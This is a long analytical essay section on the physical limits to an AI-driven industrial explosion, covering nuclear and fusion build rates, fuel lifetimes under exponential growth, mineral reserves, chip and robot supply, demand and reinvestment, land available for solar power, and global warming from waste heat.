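Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). That is an average output of 0.31 terawatts, about the same as solar power. But nuclear capacity is barely growing. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 3 gigawatts of new reactors came online in 2025 and 3 gigawatts retired, leaving the total at 420 gigawatts.

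The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* gives a slightly higher figure of 4.4 gigawatts of nuclear capacity added and compares it with 793 gigawatts of new solar and wind, 180 times as much. That ratio overstates the difference in electricity output, because reactors run most of the time. If the new solar and wind plants average a sixth of their rated power and the reactors average 84%, the solar and wind plants generate about 36 times as much electricity.

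Reactors take a long time to build. WISE (2025), an anti-nuclear campaign group, calculates that the seven reactors that started up in 2024 took an average of 9.6 years from the start of construction to grid connection. China has built some in about six years, and it has by far the largest programme, with 37 reactors under construction according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. The industry's World Nuclear Association thinks capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts by 2050, which would mean doubling about every 14 years, slow by the standards of an industrial explosion. Even tripling capacity by then would eventually require building reactors at about six times the present rate, according to the association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026).

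Binder puts the energy payback time of present-day power sources, including nuclear, at around a year, so construction time matters more than embodied energy. A ten-year project that uses energy at an even pace uses it, on average, five years before the plant starts running. With that delay and a one-year payback, his formula allows a growth rate of only 0.27 a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. To sustain that rate, builders would need 13 times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If construction took two years, the doubling time would fall to 15 months. Companies developing small reactors hope to shorten construction by making most of the parts in factories.

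Geologists have identified about 8 million tonnes of uranium that miners could recover at tolerable cost. Reactors use roughly 65,000 tonnes a year, so the uranium would last about 120 years at today's rate. But nuclear power supplies only a small part of the world's energy, and the same uranium could supply all of it for only about six years. It would run out that quickly because today's reactors split less than 1% of the atoms in uranium. Most of the atoms are uranium-238, which ordinary reactors largely leave unused.

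A breeder reactor converts uranium-238 into plutonium, which it can then split. This could raise the energy from each tonne of uranium about a hundredfold, but the number of breeders would grow slowly. A one-gigawatt breeder needs several tonnes of plutonium or uranium-235 to start, and most designs would take a decade or more to produce enough surplus plutonium to start another. If each gigawatt needed 10 tonnes of uranium-235, the 8 million tonnes of known uranium could start about 6 TW of breeders. After that, the fleet could grow only as fast as it bred plutonium.

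Seawater could ease this shortage. The oceans contain about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, more than 500 times the identified resources on land, including enough uranium-235 to start thousands of terawatts of breeders. But each kilogram of uranium is spread through about 300,000 tonnes of water, and researchers have collected only small amounts, using special plastic fibres.

### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most projects plan to use deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater, and tritium, a radioactive form so rare that reactors would have to make it from lithium.

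No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. In 2025 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, obtained 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, but each shot takes about 300 megajoules of electricity. ITER, an international reactor that has been under construction in France since 2010, is scheduled to begin experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Two American companies have much earlier targets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to switch on its SPARC test reactor in 2027, and Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

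Working fusion reactors would still multiply slowly if they were large. A reactor supplies no power until it is complete, whereas a solar field can start as soon as workers connect the first hectare. If a fusion plant were so light that it recovered its embodied energy in ten days, but still took ten years to build, Binder's formula gives a doubling time of 11 months. That is only about three times faster than with a one-year energy payback. Even this rate is unrealistic, because the plants under construction would need more than 2,000 times the capacity of those in operation.

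Getting enough tritium to start new fusion reactors adds another delay. A reactor with one gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. If it makes 5% more than it burns, the surplus is 2.8 kilograms a year. Accumulating enough for a new reactor would then take nearly two years if that reactor needed 5 kilograms to start. Existing civilian stocks total only a few tens of kilograms.

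Whether these objections apply depends on the kind of machine. A fusion generator that used only deuterium and that a factory could build in weeks would avoid most of them, but nobody has shown that such a generator is possible.

### Wind, water and the Earth's heat

Binder excludes wind and hydropower because they are too small for a much larger economy. Dams at every practical site could supply about 2 TW. Estimates for wind over land range from tens of terawatts to a few hundred, enough to replace today's energy supply but far below the 6,000 TW available from solar power.

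Heat escapes from the Earth's interior at about 47 TW, mostly too thinly spread to use. The hot rock below stores much more heat, but a geothermal plant that extracts heat faster than it flows in gradually cools the rock around its wells. Very large-scale geothermal power would therefore also deplete a stored supply of heat.

### How long a stock lasts when use keeps doubling

People often estimate the life of a fuel by dividing the stock by present use. Miners now extract about 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, so 10,000 billion tonnes would last about 1,100 years. This is misleading if use is growing. For a stock S, a starting rate of use R and a doubling time of one year, the fuel lasts

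t = log₂(1 + 0.693 × S/R) years.

The table assumes that one fuel supplies all the world's energy, starting at today's 600 exajoules a year.

| Fuel | Stock (exajoules) | Life at constant use | Life if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified uranium, today's reactors | 3,600 | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| Oil | 9,200 | 15 years | 3.5 years |
| Gas | 28,000 | 47 years | 5.1 years |
| Coal | 200,000 | 330 years | 7.9 years |
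| Identified uranium, breeders | 360,000 | 600 years | 8.7 years |
| Lithium on land, for tritium | 2.7 million | 4,500 years | 12 years |
| Uranium in seawater, breeders | 200 million | 340,000 years | 18 years |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.6 × 10^13 | 27 billion years | 34 years |

The coal figure assumes 20 gigajoules per tonne, and the nuclear rows exclude construction times and the fuel needed to start each reactor. Errors in the estimates of the larger stocks make little difference, because when energy use doubles every year, a stock twice as large lasts only about one year longer. Deuterium could supply today's economy for longer than the Sun will shine, but at this growth rate it would run out in 34 years. By then, power use would be nearly a thousandth of the Sun's output, though waste heat would have stopped growth on Earth long before.

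A coal-powered economy would be using about 4,400 TW when its coal ran out. Solar power on land would reach its ceiling of 6,000 TW almost as soon, after doubling every year for 8.3 years, but the economy could stay at that level for as long as people maintained the panels.

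## Materials, chips, robots and demand as competing limits

Free energy would not make an automated economy grow much faster if the economy kept today's equipment. In Binder's model, free energy raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

At a growth rate of 1.15 a year, an economy needs 0.87 years of output to duplicate its existing equipment. If energy were free, it would need 0.67 years. Energy therefore accounts for a little under a quarter of the time, so it is not really the binding constraint in an economy that burns fuel.

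Binder's all-electric solar economy grows at 0.48 a year at most, so it needs 2.08 years of output to match its equipment. If its other industries work as they do in the fuel-burning economy, energy accounts for about two-thirds of that time, and free energy would raise its growth rate to about 1.5 a year too. Energy's share is this large only with solar farms like today's. Binder's plastic-film system could double in about 16 days, but an economy that used it would still grow at no more than about 1.5 a year until engineers also redesigned the steelworks and machine shops.

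The economy grows at only 1.5 a year because its industries need one another's products, not because of any single industry. Machine tools, with a payback time of 29 days, would by themselves allow growth of 12.6 a year. Suppose that adding $1 of yearly steel output takes 50 cents of tools, and adding $1 of yearly tool output takes 50 cents of steel. Neither industry uses its own product, but together they cannot grow faster than 2 a year, or one doubling every four months.

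### Minerals

A solar power system that kept doubling would eventually use up the known deposits of several elements. The table gives Binder's estimates, in millions of tonnes, of the material in his plastic-film system, including its batteries and power lines. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today. The last column divides the reserves by the material needed for each terawatt.

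| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
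| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine run short first, after fewer than two doublings from present energy use. Neither shortage looks decisive. Only the light-absorbing crystals contain caesium, and Binder thinks engineers could design them without it. Seawater holds far more iodine than the system would need, though extracting it would cost more. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, mineral nodules on the deep seabed in one zone of the Pacific contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land. No company had mined the nodules commercially by 2025, mainly because the international rules were unfinished.

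Binder's figures imply that copper would become scarce before panels covered most of the land, although he writes that this would happen only afterward. Reserves would run out at less than a fifth of the 6,000 TW available from land, and the 1,500 million tonnes he lists as total resources would last only to about 1,700 TW. His statement holds if miners also find the deposits that geologists expect but have not located, which would bring the total to 5,000 or 6,000 million tonnes, roughly what full coverage requires.

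Ore quality would fall long before that. Miners in 1900 dug ore containing about 2% copper, and today's ore averages about 0.5%. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment and buildings would take about that much copper again. Binder estimates that the grade would then fall to 0.37%. For a stock ten times today's size, it would fall to about 0.15%, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do today.

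In ore with more than about 0.1% copper, the copper forms separate mineral grains, which a mill can free by crushing the rock. In ordinary rock, which contains less, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and a refinery would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. The geologist Brian Skinner described this barrier in 1976, and Binder cites estimates that crossing it multiplies the energy required by 100 to 1,000.

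Getting copper by methods that use far more energy would turn a shortage of copper for the solar power system into a shortage of energy. Each kilowatt of the system contains about 0.9 kilograms of copper. Producing that much copper now takes about 33 megajoules, or nine hours of the system's output. The system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. If copper took 100 times as much energy to produce, it would add 38 days to that time. At 1,000 times as much, it would add more than a year.

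Aluminium could ease a shortage of copper. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight, although its cross-section is about 1.6 times as large. Half a kilogram of aluminium takes 38 megajoules to make, while the kilogram of copper it replaces takes 37, so the switch would take almost no extra energy. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as bulky as those wound with copper.

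Scarce metals have little effect on Binder's growth rates for the whole economy, because mining is a small part of it. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much, the rate would fall to 0.58. These figures assume that the metal is available at some price. That price could be very high for dysprosium, which helps the magnets in powerful motors withstand heat. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earth elements, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of the mixture for each tonne of it.

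The table also covers only one complete set of equipment, and Binder designed every part to last a year. Replacing an 18 TW system every year without recycling would take 16 million tonnes of copper a year, about 70% of current mine production, and more nickel than the world now mines. Reserves hold enough caesium for three such systems, enough iodine for four and enough tin for 27. At 6,000 TW, a single year's replacement would use about as much copper as geologists expect all deposits to contain, and nearly twice the known reserves of iron.

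A solar power system on that scale could therefore be sustained only if its owners recycled almost all its materials or made its parts last longer. Recycling 99% of the copper would still leave 53 million tonnes to mine each year, more than twice today's output. If the copper parts also lasted 25 years, the figure would fall to about 2 million tonnes. Cables and power lines can easily last that long, and builders would have strong reasons to make them durable once growth slowed.

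### Advanced chips

Chips are a small part of the automated economy that Binder describes. Data centres make up about 0.5% of its output and robot factories 1.4%. But a cheap input can still limit the rest of the economy if nobody can make more of it.

In a comment on the first part of Binder's series, a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the world's equipment every year. Binder replied that his calculation covers the growth possible once investors have built the best mix of equipment for growing, not the growth possible from today's stock. He argued that chip factories would then be too small a share of all equipment to matter much, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long waits. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside one of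 the broader industries in his tables.

The reader was not convinced, and thought everything depends on whether a huge rise in spending can quickly expand an exceptionally complex industry. The limit might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. The same reader thought chips might soon hold back AI companies more than money or energy does. Another reader pointed to computer memory as an example of what happens when demand suddenly accelerates, but neither gave figures.

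Binder's method cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that doubling spending on an industry doubles its output. That assumption is reasonable for cement but much less certain for the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest patterns on chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States sets out the pessimistic case in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The essay imagines AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed, and predicts that production of advanced chips would then grow by about 17% or 18% a year over the next two or three years, up from 14%. Capable humanoid robots would not change this, because machines already do nearly all the work in an advanced chip factory except repairs. The engineer's reasons are mostly about time:

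- A new factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build.
- An EUV machine costs about $300 million, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembling and installing it takes seven to nine months.
- A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps, and engineers need one or two years of trial runs before enough of the chips work.

The engineer calls the growth figures "ultimately a guess". The essay also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. Only the yearly figure is plausible, because selling 65 a quarter would bring in $78 billion a year, far more than ASML earns from all its products.

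Most items on this list are delays, and a delay alone does not limit how many factories a company can build at once. If a chip factory takes four years to build and spending is even, the average dollar is spent two years before the factory is finished. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, that delay makes the factory e^(0.59 × 2), or 3.3, times as expensive. Binder found that making robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so a threefold rise in the cost of chip factories would be tolerable.

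Whether ASML and its suppliers could multiply their own output matters more. The engineer says a rise from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years would be a reason to reconsider. That would be a doubling every 15 months, close to the pace Binder calculates for the whole economy. The two therefore disagree about whether an industry that grinds near-perfect mirrors can expand as fast as one that makes steel, which no such industry has yet tried to do. The engineer's forecast covers only the first two or three years and assumes that today's suppliers remain hard to expand, so it does not rule out faster growth later.

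Manufacturers could also make older chips, as another reader suggested. Nvidia's V100, which was made without EUV machines, does about a fifth as much computing per joule as the newer B200. Relying on such chips would partly ease the chip shortage but require more power, and companies would have to make many more of them.

### Robots and the work left to people

The number of chips the robots would need is very uncertain. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes a quadrillion operations a second. At that rate, one modern AI chip could run nearly four robots. His model of the transition has about 20 million robots after four years, which would need roughly 5 million chips, plus those for AI systems that do office work. But plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If a robot needs 100 times as much computing, 20 million robots would need more than 500 million chips,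 and chip production would very likely limit the number of robots.

The robot bodies look easier to supply. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares Binder's projection with work by the research group Epoch AI, which considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030 if demand rises sharply. Epoch AI also finds that established types of robot have doubled every 10 to 16 months. The world's total stock of robots has grown much more slowly, and its latest doubling took six years, according to Forethought. So the comparison supports the first few years of the projection better than the later rise to hundreds of millions.

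Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because workers who lost other jobs could move into the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. This assumes that nearly everyone could learn the remaining tasks, which is reasonable for jobs with short training, such as entry-level technicians in chip factories, who can start after eight to ten weeks, but not for tasks that few people can do.

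### Construction delays and the shift to heavy industry

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how much construction and delivery delays would slow an automated economy with plants staffed day and night. The table shows the maximum annual growth rate for different average delays. The average delay for a building is about half its construction time.

| Average delay for equipment | No delay for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
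|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Delays in delivering equipment slow growth slightly more than equal delays in finishing buildings. Even the worst combination of delays in the table gives a doubling time of 18 months. But the calculation applies the same delay to all equipment, so it doesn't account for a single part that takes far longer to deliver than the rest.

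Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition using 71 American industries. In the model, a planner chooses how much each industry produces and where to invest, while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since it starts from a low base. Among the industries essential to growth, utilities, mainly electricity, take the longest to expand.

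| Utility output | Years, plants run as they do now | Years, plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times leave out construction delays. With average delays of about four to six months, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. The second takes less time because the economy has many more machine builders by then.

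Electricity is slow to expand because power stations need a lot of equipment and because electricity is already a large industry, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect towards growth. Binder nevertheless identifies the shortage of machine-building industries as the binding constraint in this period. A country that wanted to grow quickly would therefore gain from expanding its machine-tool and metal industries before full automation arrived, even if it expected power to be the limit.

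The planner could also scrap existing buildings and equipment for materials, but this would save a few months at most, even if almost everything were reusable. The American economy has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of the surplus is in houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which people still use and which contain little that a factory needs.

### Would anyone want so much output?

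Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy everything. Companies today produce goods because some person eventually wants them. As long as people remain in control, their wants should limit growth, since nobody needs a new car every other day.

The demand objection is weak for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new products. That is over three doublings, which would take about seven years on his schedule of four years for the first, two for the second and one for each after that. One reader doubted that people could afford these goods if robots took their jobs. That depends on who owns the machines, but concentrated ownership could reduce sales, because owners who are already rich may not want ten times as many houses.

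The objection about demand becomes stronger later, because ordinary consumption would not obviously grow enough to use all the solar power available from land. Using all of it would mean about 300 times present energy use, which is some 30 times what it would take for everyone to be as affluent as Americans if energy use rose in step with output.

Replies to the reader mostly relied on rivalry. Countries or companies could compete to build weapons or to remake the world according to an ideology, and such projects have no natural limit. Binder also expects owners to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's output. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would be more than twice as large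 after two years. Binder argues that rivalry would undermine regulation too, because a government that banned the robots would see its neighbours profit from them, and some government would eventually allow them.

The original reader answered, fairly, that arms races and giant monuments are particular scenarios, not the normal continuation of today's economy. Rivalry is common now, but the world spends only about 2.5% of its output on armed forces, and governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons. The prospect of fourfold superiority within two years might well change their behaviour, though it would also give them a much stronger reason to negotiate limits or to attack a rival before it pulled ahead.

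Vasco Grilo, a reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objected that showing an explosion is possible is little evidence that it is likely. This applies especially to demand, because input-output tables record how much steel a factory needs but not whether its future owners would choose to build a hundred more. Binder partly agrees, describing forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen and granting that they may be right. But growth could also stay slow after full automation if owners chose to consume most of what their machines produced.

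Economists have a standard formula for how much people would choose to reinvest:

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η.

Here g is the fastest growth that production allows, ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2.

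In Binder's example, people reinvest a little over half of output instead of all of it, which cuts growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year. This corresponds to an η of 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1, and the economy doubles about every 26 months. It would double in 15 months with an η of 1 and a ρ of 0.02, and in 34 months with an η of 2 and a ρ of 0.1. If people feared a catastrophe so much that ρ rose to 0.3, the doubling time with an η of 1.5 would be about 42 months.

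Saving has a smaller effect at the start. In Binder's model of the transition, reinvesting more than about 70% of output brings no benefit, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Even if people consumed 80% of output, electricity production would double in under six years with plants running day and night, not counting construction delays.

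## How much energy the Earth can supply and shed as heat

The size of the Earth would eventually limit an industrial explosion here, however much owners reinvested. Sunlight falls on a fixed area, which limits how much solar power the Earth can supply. Nearly all the energy people use also ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of extra heat by becoming warmer. Both limits are far above present energy use, but an economy that doubled every year would reach them within about a decade.

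### From sunlight to electricity

About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere. Clouds and air reflect or absorb nearly half of it before it gets to the surface, and most of the rest falls on the sea. The table shows how much electricity the light that falls on land could supply, using solar panels that turn 25% of the light into electricity and lose a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring.

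| Stage | Average (W per square metre) | Total (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 340 | 174,000 |
| Sunlight at the surface, land and sea | 185 | 94,000 |
| Sunlight at the surface, land only | 185 | 28,000 |
| Electricity from panels on all land | 46 | 6,900 |
| The same after losses | 37 | 5,500 |

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives 6,000 TW for solar panels covering all land. Binder's figure is a little higher because he assumes all land yields as much as a sunny site, 40 watts per square metre. Both totals include Antarctica and Greenland, which make up about a tenth of the land and are dark for months at a time.

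Less power than this would reach the factories, because the batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line in Binder's design mean that each delivered watt needs about 50% more panels. Panels on all land could then deliver about 4,000 TW around the clock, about 210 times present energy supply.

Carl Shulman estimated in 2020 that solar panels over the whole Earth, including the oceans, could supply about 1,000 times as much energy as civilisation uses, and more than 100 times as much as all plants and algae capture. He assumed panels as good as the best laboratory cells, which convert 39% of ordinary sunlight, and divided the incoming sunlight by four to allow for clouds, air and the angle of the light. Dividing by four is too pessimistic, because slanting light spreads over more ground without reducing the total, and clouds and air remove less than half. But 39% is about twice what Binder's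 panels deliver after losses. The two differences roughly cancel, so the assumptions in the table, applied to land and sea together, also give 1,000 times present use, or 19,000 TW.

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman supposed that people might harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth (10,000 to 20,000 TW), which he said would be enough for a million watts per person. If computers and robots became as efficient as the human brain (20 watts) and body (100 watts), each person's share could run 50,000 AI systems that each matched a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour, the work of those AI systems would be worth about $44 billion a year (Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion).

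Panels on land could not supply even the lower end of his range. At 37 watts per square metre, generating 10,000 TW would take just over half of the Earth's surface, and 20,000 TW would take slightly more than all of it, so reaching 10% would require better panels than Binder's.

### Oceans, farmland and wild land

The oceans could add about 13,000 TW. Floating solar farms already work on reservoirs, where one analyst puts the extra cost at 10% to 15%. On the open sea, they would also have to deal with waves, salt and long distances to shore. Binder's plastic film would need a platform strong enough to survive storms. Shulman thinks builders would turn to the sea only once land became expensive, and that demand on this scale would require either AI and robots or centuries of population growth.

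Farms take up about a third of all land, and it is physically possible to cover them with panels and still feed everyone. The food that eight billion people eat supplies about 0.8 TW. If indoor farms turned 1% of their electricity into food energy, feeding everyone would take 80 TW, a small part of what the panels would supply. Somebody would still have to build the indoor farms before panels covered the fields, and make sure that people who had lost their jobs and land could afford the food.

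Wild plants and animals are much harder to accommodate. Covering all land with film would block light and rain from the ground and destroy nearly every forest and grassland. A government that wanted to keep them could restrict panels to deserts, which make up about a third of the land and could supply roughly 2,000 TW. This would give up only 1.6 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach the desert limit just 19 months before it would have filled all the land. Once it reached that limit, the pressure to build on farms and forests would be intense.

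### How added heat warms the Earth

The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs. Warmer objects radiate more, in proportion to the fourth power of their absolute temperature, so a planet with an extra source of heat warms until the extra radiation balances it. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write the balance for each square metre as

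S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share the planet reflects, about 0.3. S is divided by four because a sphere has four times the area of the disc of light it intercepts. Q is the heat people add. On the other side, T is the surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C), and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The factor τ accounts for greenhouse gases, which send part of the surface's radiation back down. At present τ is about 0.61, and the Earth absorbs and radiates about 238 watts per square metre.

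A 1% rise in absolute temperature increases the radiation by about 4%. For small amounts of added heat, the warming is therefore

ΔT ≈ T × Q / (S(1 − A)).

A thousand terawatts of heat spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres comes to 1.96 watts per square metre. This would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C (288 × 1.96 / 953). Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, so this heat would have half the effect.

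The formula keeps A and τ fixed, but both change as the Earth warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground. With these feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the Earth by 2.5°C to 4°C in the long run, compared with about 1.2°C without them. The last column of the table assumes that heat released at the surface sets off the same feedbacks.

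| Added heat (TW) | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (present energy use) | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.02–0.04°C |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.06°C | 0.1–0.2°C |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.6°C | 1.2–2.0°C |
| 6,000 | 12 | 3.5°C | 7–12°C |

The last row extends the estimates well beyond the conditions climate scientists have studied. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against climate simulations of industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.36°C of warming, while the simulations give 0.44°C to 0.54°C. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, but the simulated warming is 20% to 50% greater, as one would expect if feedbacks matter.

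Waste heat hardly affects the global climate at present. Balbi and Lingam compare the 0.04 watts per square metre it adds with the 2.7 that greenhouse gases from human activity trap. But waste heat already raises temperatures noticeably in large cities, where people use a lot of energy in a small area.

A fast-growing economy would release somewhat less energy as heat than it used, because some of the energy would stay in its products, such as iron made from ore. An economy that put everything into copying Binder's solar power system might store up to the Gibbs floor, between a quarter and a third of the energy it used. Once growth stopped, nearly all of the energy it used would become heat.

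### How much warming is too much?

The limit on added heat depends on what people want to preserve. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, according to models that include species' dependence on one another. Warming of about 42°C would send so much water vapour into the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans. By their formula, which leaves out feedbacks, these thresholds correspond to about 10,400 TW and 88,000 TW of added heat.

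In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), Mullan and Haqq-Misra use a limit of 12°C of warming, at which heat stress would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. They calculate that energy use of 22,000 TW would cause this much warming. Energy use would reach that level around 2370 if it grew by 2% a year, and around 2120 if it grew by 7%.

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of its industrial era. If that era is taken to start in 1800, when people used about 0.7 TW, their formula gives about 970 years to the 6°C threshold and 1,180 years to the loss of the oceans.

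Another of the paper's results is much too low. It puts the most energy a civilisation could use before its planet lost its liquid water at the equivalent of about 300 to 1,000 TW, but by the paper's own formula, 1,000 TW would warm the Earth by only 0.6°C. This is probably a units error, because the figures fit if the calculation used starlight as a multiple of the Earth's sunlight where the equation needs watts per square metre.

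### Heat from fuel and heat from solar panels

Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, so all of it is new heat. A power station that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 2.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, counting the heat from using the electricity. Fusion would also add new heat, and so would solar power beamed down from space, because the Earth would not otherwise have absorbed that sunlight.

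Solar panels on the ground add heat only when they are darker than the surface they cover. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for computing because they use energy that was already arriving, but this overlooks the heat added by darker panels. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) calls carbon-free energy a "temporary palliative" because more generating capacity would still heat the atmosphere, which is not always true of solar power.

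Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a solar panel reflects 10%. Where 200 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre, the sand absorbs 130 watts and the panel absorbs 180. The panel converts 40 of those watts into electricity, which turns into heat wherever people use it. All 180 watts therefore end up as heat, 50 more than with bare sand. But the air would have absorbed or scattered back about a fifth of the light that the sand reflected, so the net addition is around 40 watts. Desert solar power thus adds about one watt of heat to the Earth for each watt of electricity it generates.

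Solar panels in deserts add 40% as much heat to the Earth as a fuel-burning power station producing the same amount of electricity. Supplying 1,000 TW of electricity from deserts would take 25 million square kilometres of panels, nearly three times the area of the Sahara, and would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C before feedbacks. Panels on all the world's deserts would supply 2,000 TW and add about as much heat as a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

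Other surfaces give very different results. The next table uses typical surface reflectivities, the same panel reflectivity of 10% and an overall efficiency of 20%. It leaves out the correction for light that never escapes.

| Surface under the panels | Share of light it reflects | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow | 80% | 3.5 watts |
| Desert sand | 35% | 1.25 watts |
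| Grass or crops | 20% | 0.5 watts |
| Forest | 12% | 0.1 watts |
| Open sea | 6% | −0.2 watts |

Panels at sea would cool the Earth slightly, because they reflect more sunlight than water does. On land, limiting heat conflicts with protecting nature. Deserts have the least wildlife to lose, but panels there would add the most heat of any likely site, while panels over forests would add almost no heat through reduced reflection. Forests also cool the ground by evaporating water, but the table doesn't include this effect.

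Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power heats a planet at most 0.3 times as much as the same amount of power from fuel. They assume that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power, which understates the heating. They also assume that the panels replace a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight, the Earth's average. This overstates the heating, because most of that reflection comes from clouds, which would remain above the panels. For a bright desert the first assumption matters more, and the real figure is about three times theirs.

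Better panels could prevent much of the extra heat. A solar cell cannot use the longest infrared wavelengths, which carry roughly a fifth of the energy in sunlight. If a mirror layer behind the cell reflected them, the panel would reflect nearly as much sunlight as desert sand and still produce as much electricity as it would without the mirror. Making the layer would take some energy, which a builder in a hurry might prefer to use to make more panels.

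### Reflecting sunlight to make room for heat

An economy could also offset its heat by reflecting more sunlight. To cancel 1,000 TW, the Earth would have to reflect another 0.6% of the sunlight that reaches it. One way to do this would be to whiten the ground. If a white surface reflects 70% of sunlight and the soil under it 20%, each square metre reflects about 100 watts more, of which perhaps 75 escape to space. Cancelling 1,000 TW would then take about 13 million square kilometres of white surface, half the area of the desert panels that produced the heat.

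Aircraft could do the same with much less material by spreading fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put such particles there and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or so. But the particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or an accident interrupted the flights, the warming that the particles had prevented would arrive within a few years. Dimming the Sun also changes rainfall, since sunlight drives evaporation while waste heat is concentrated where people use energy.

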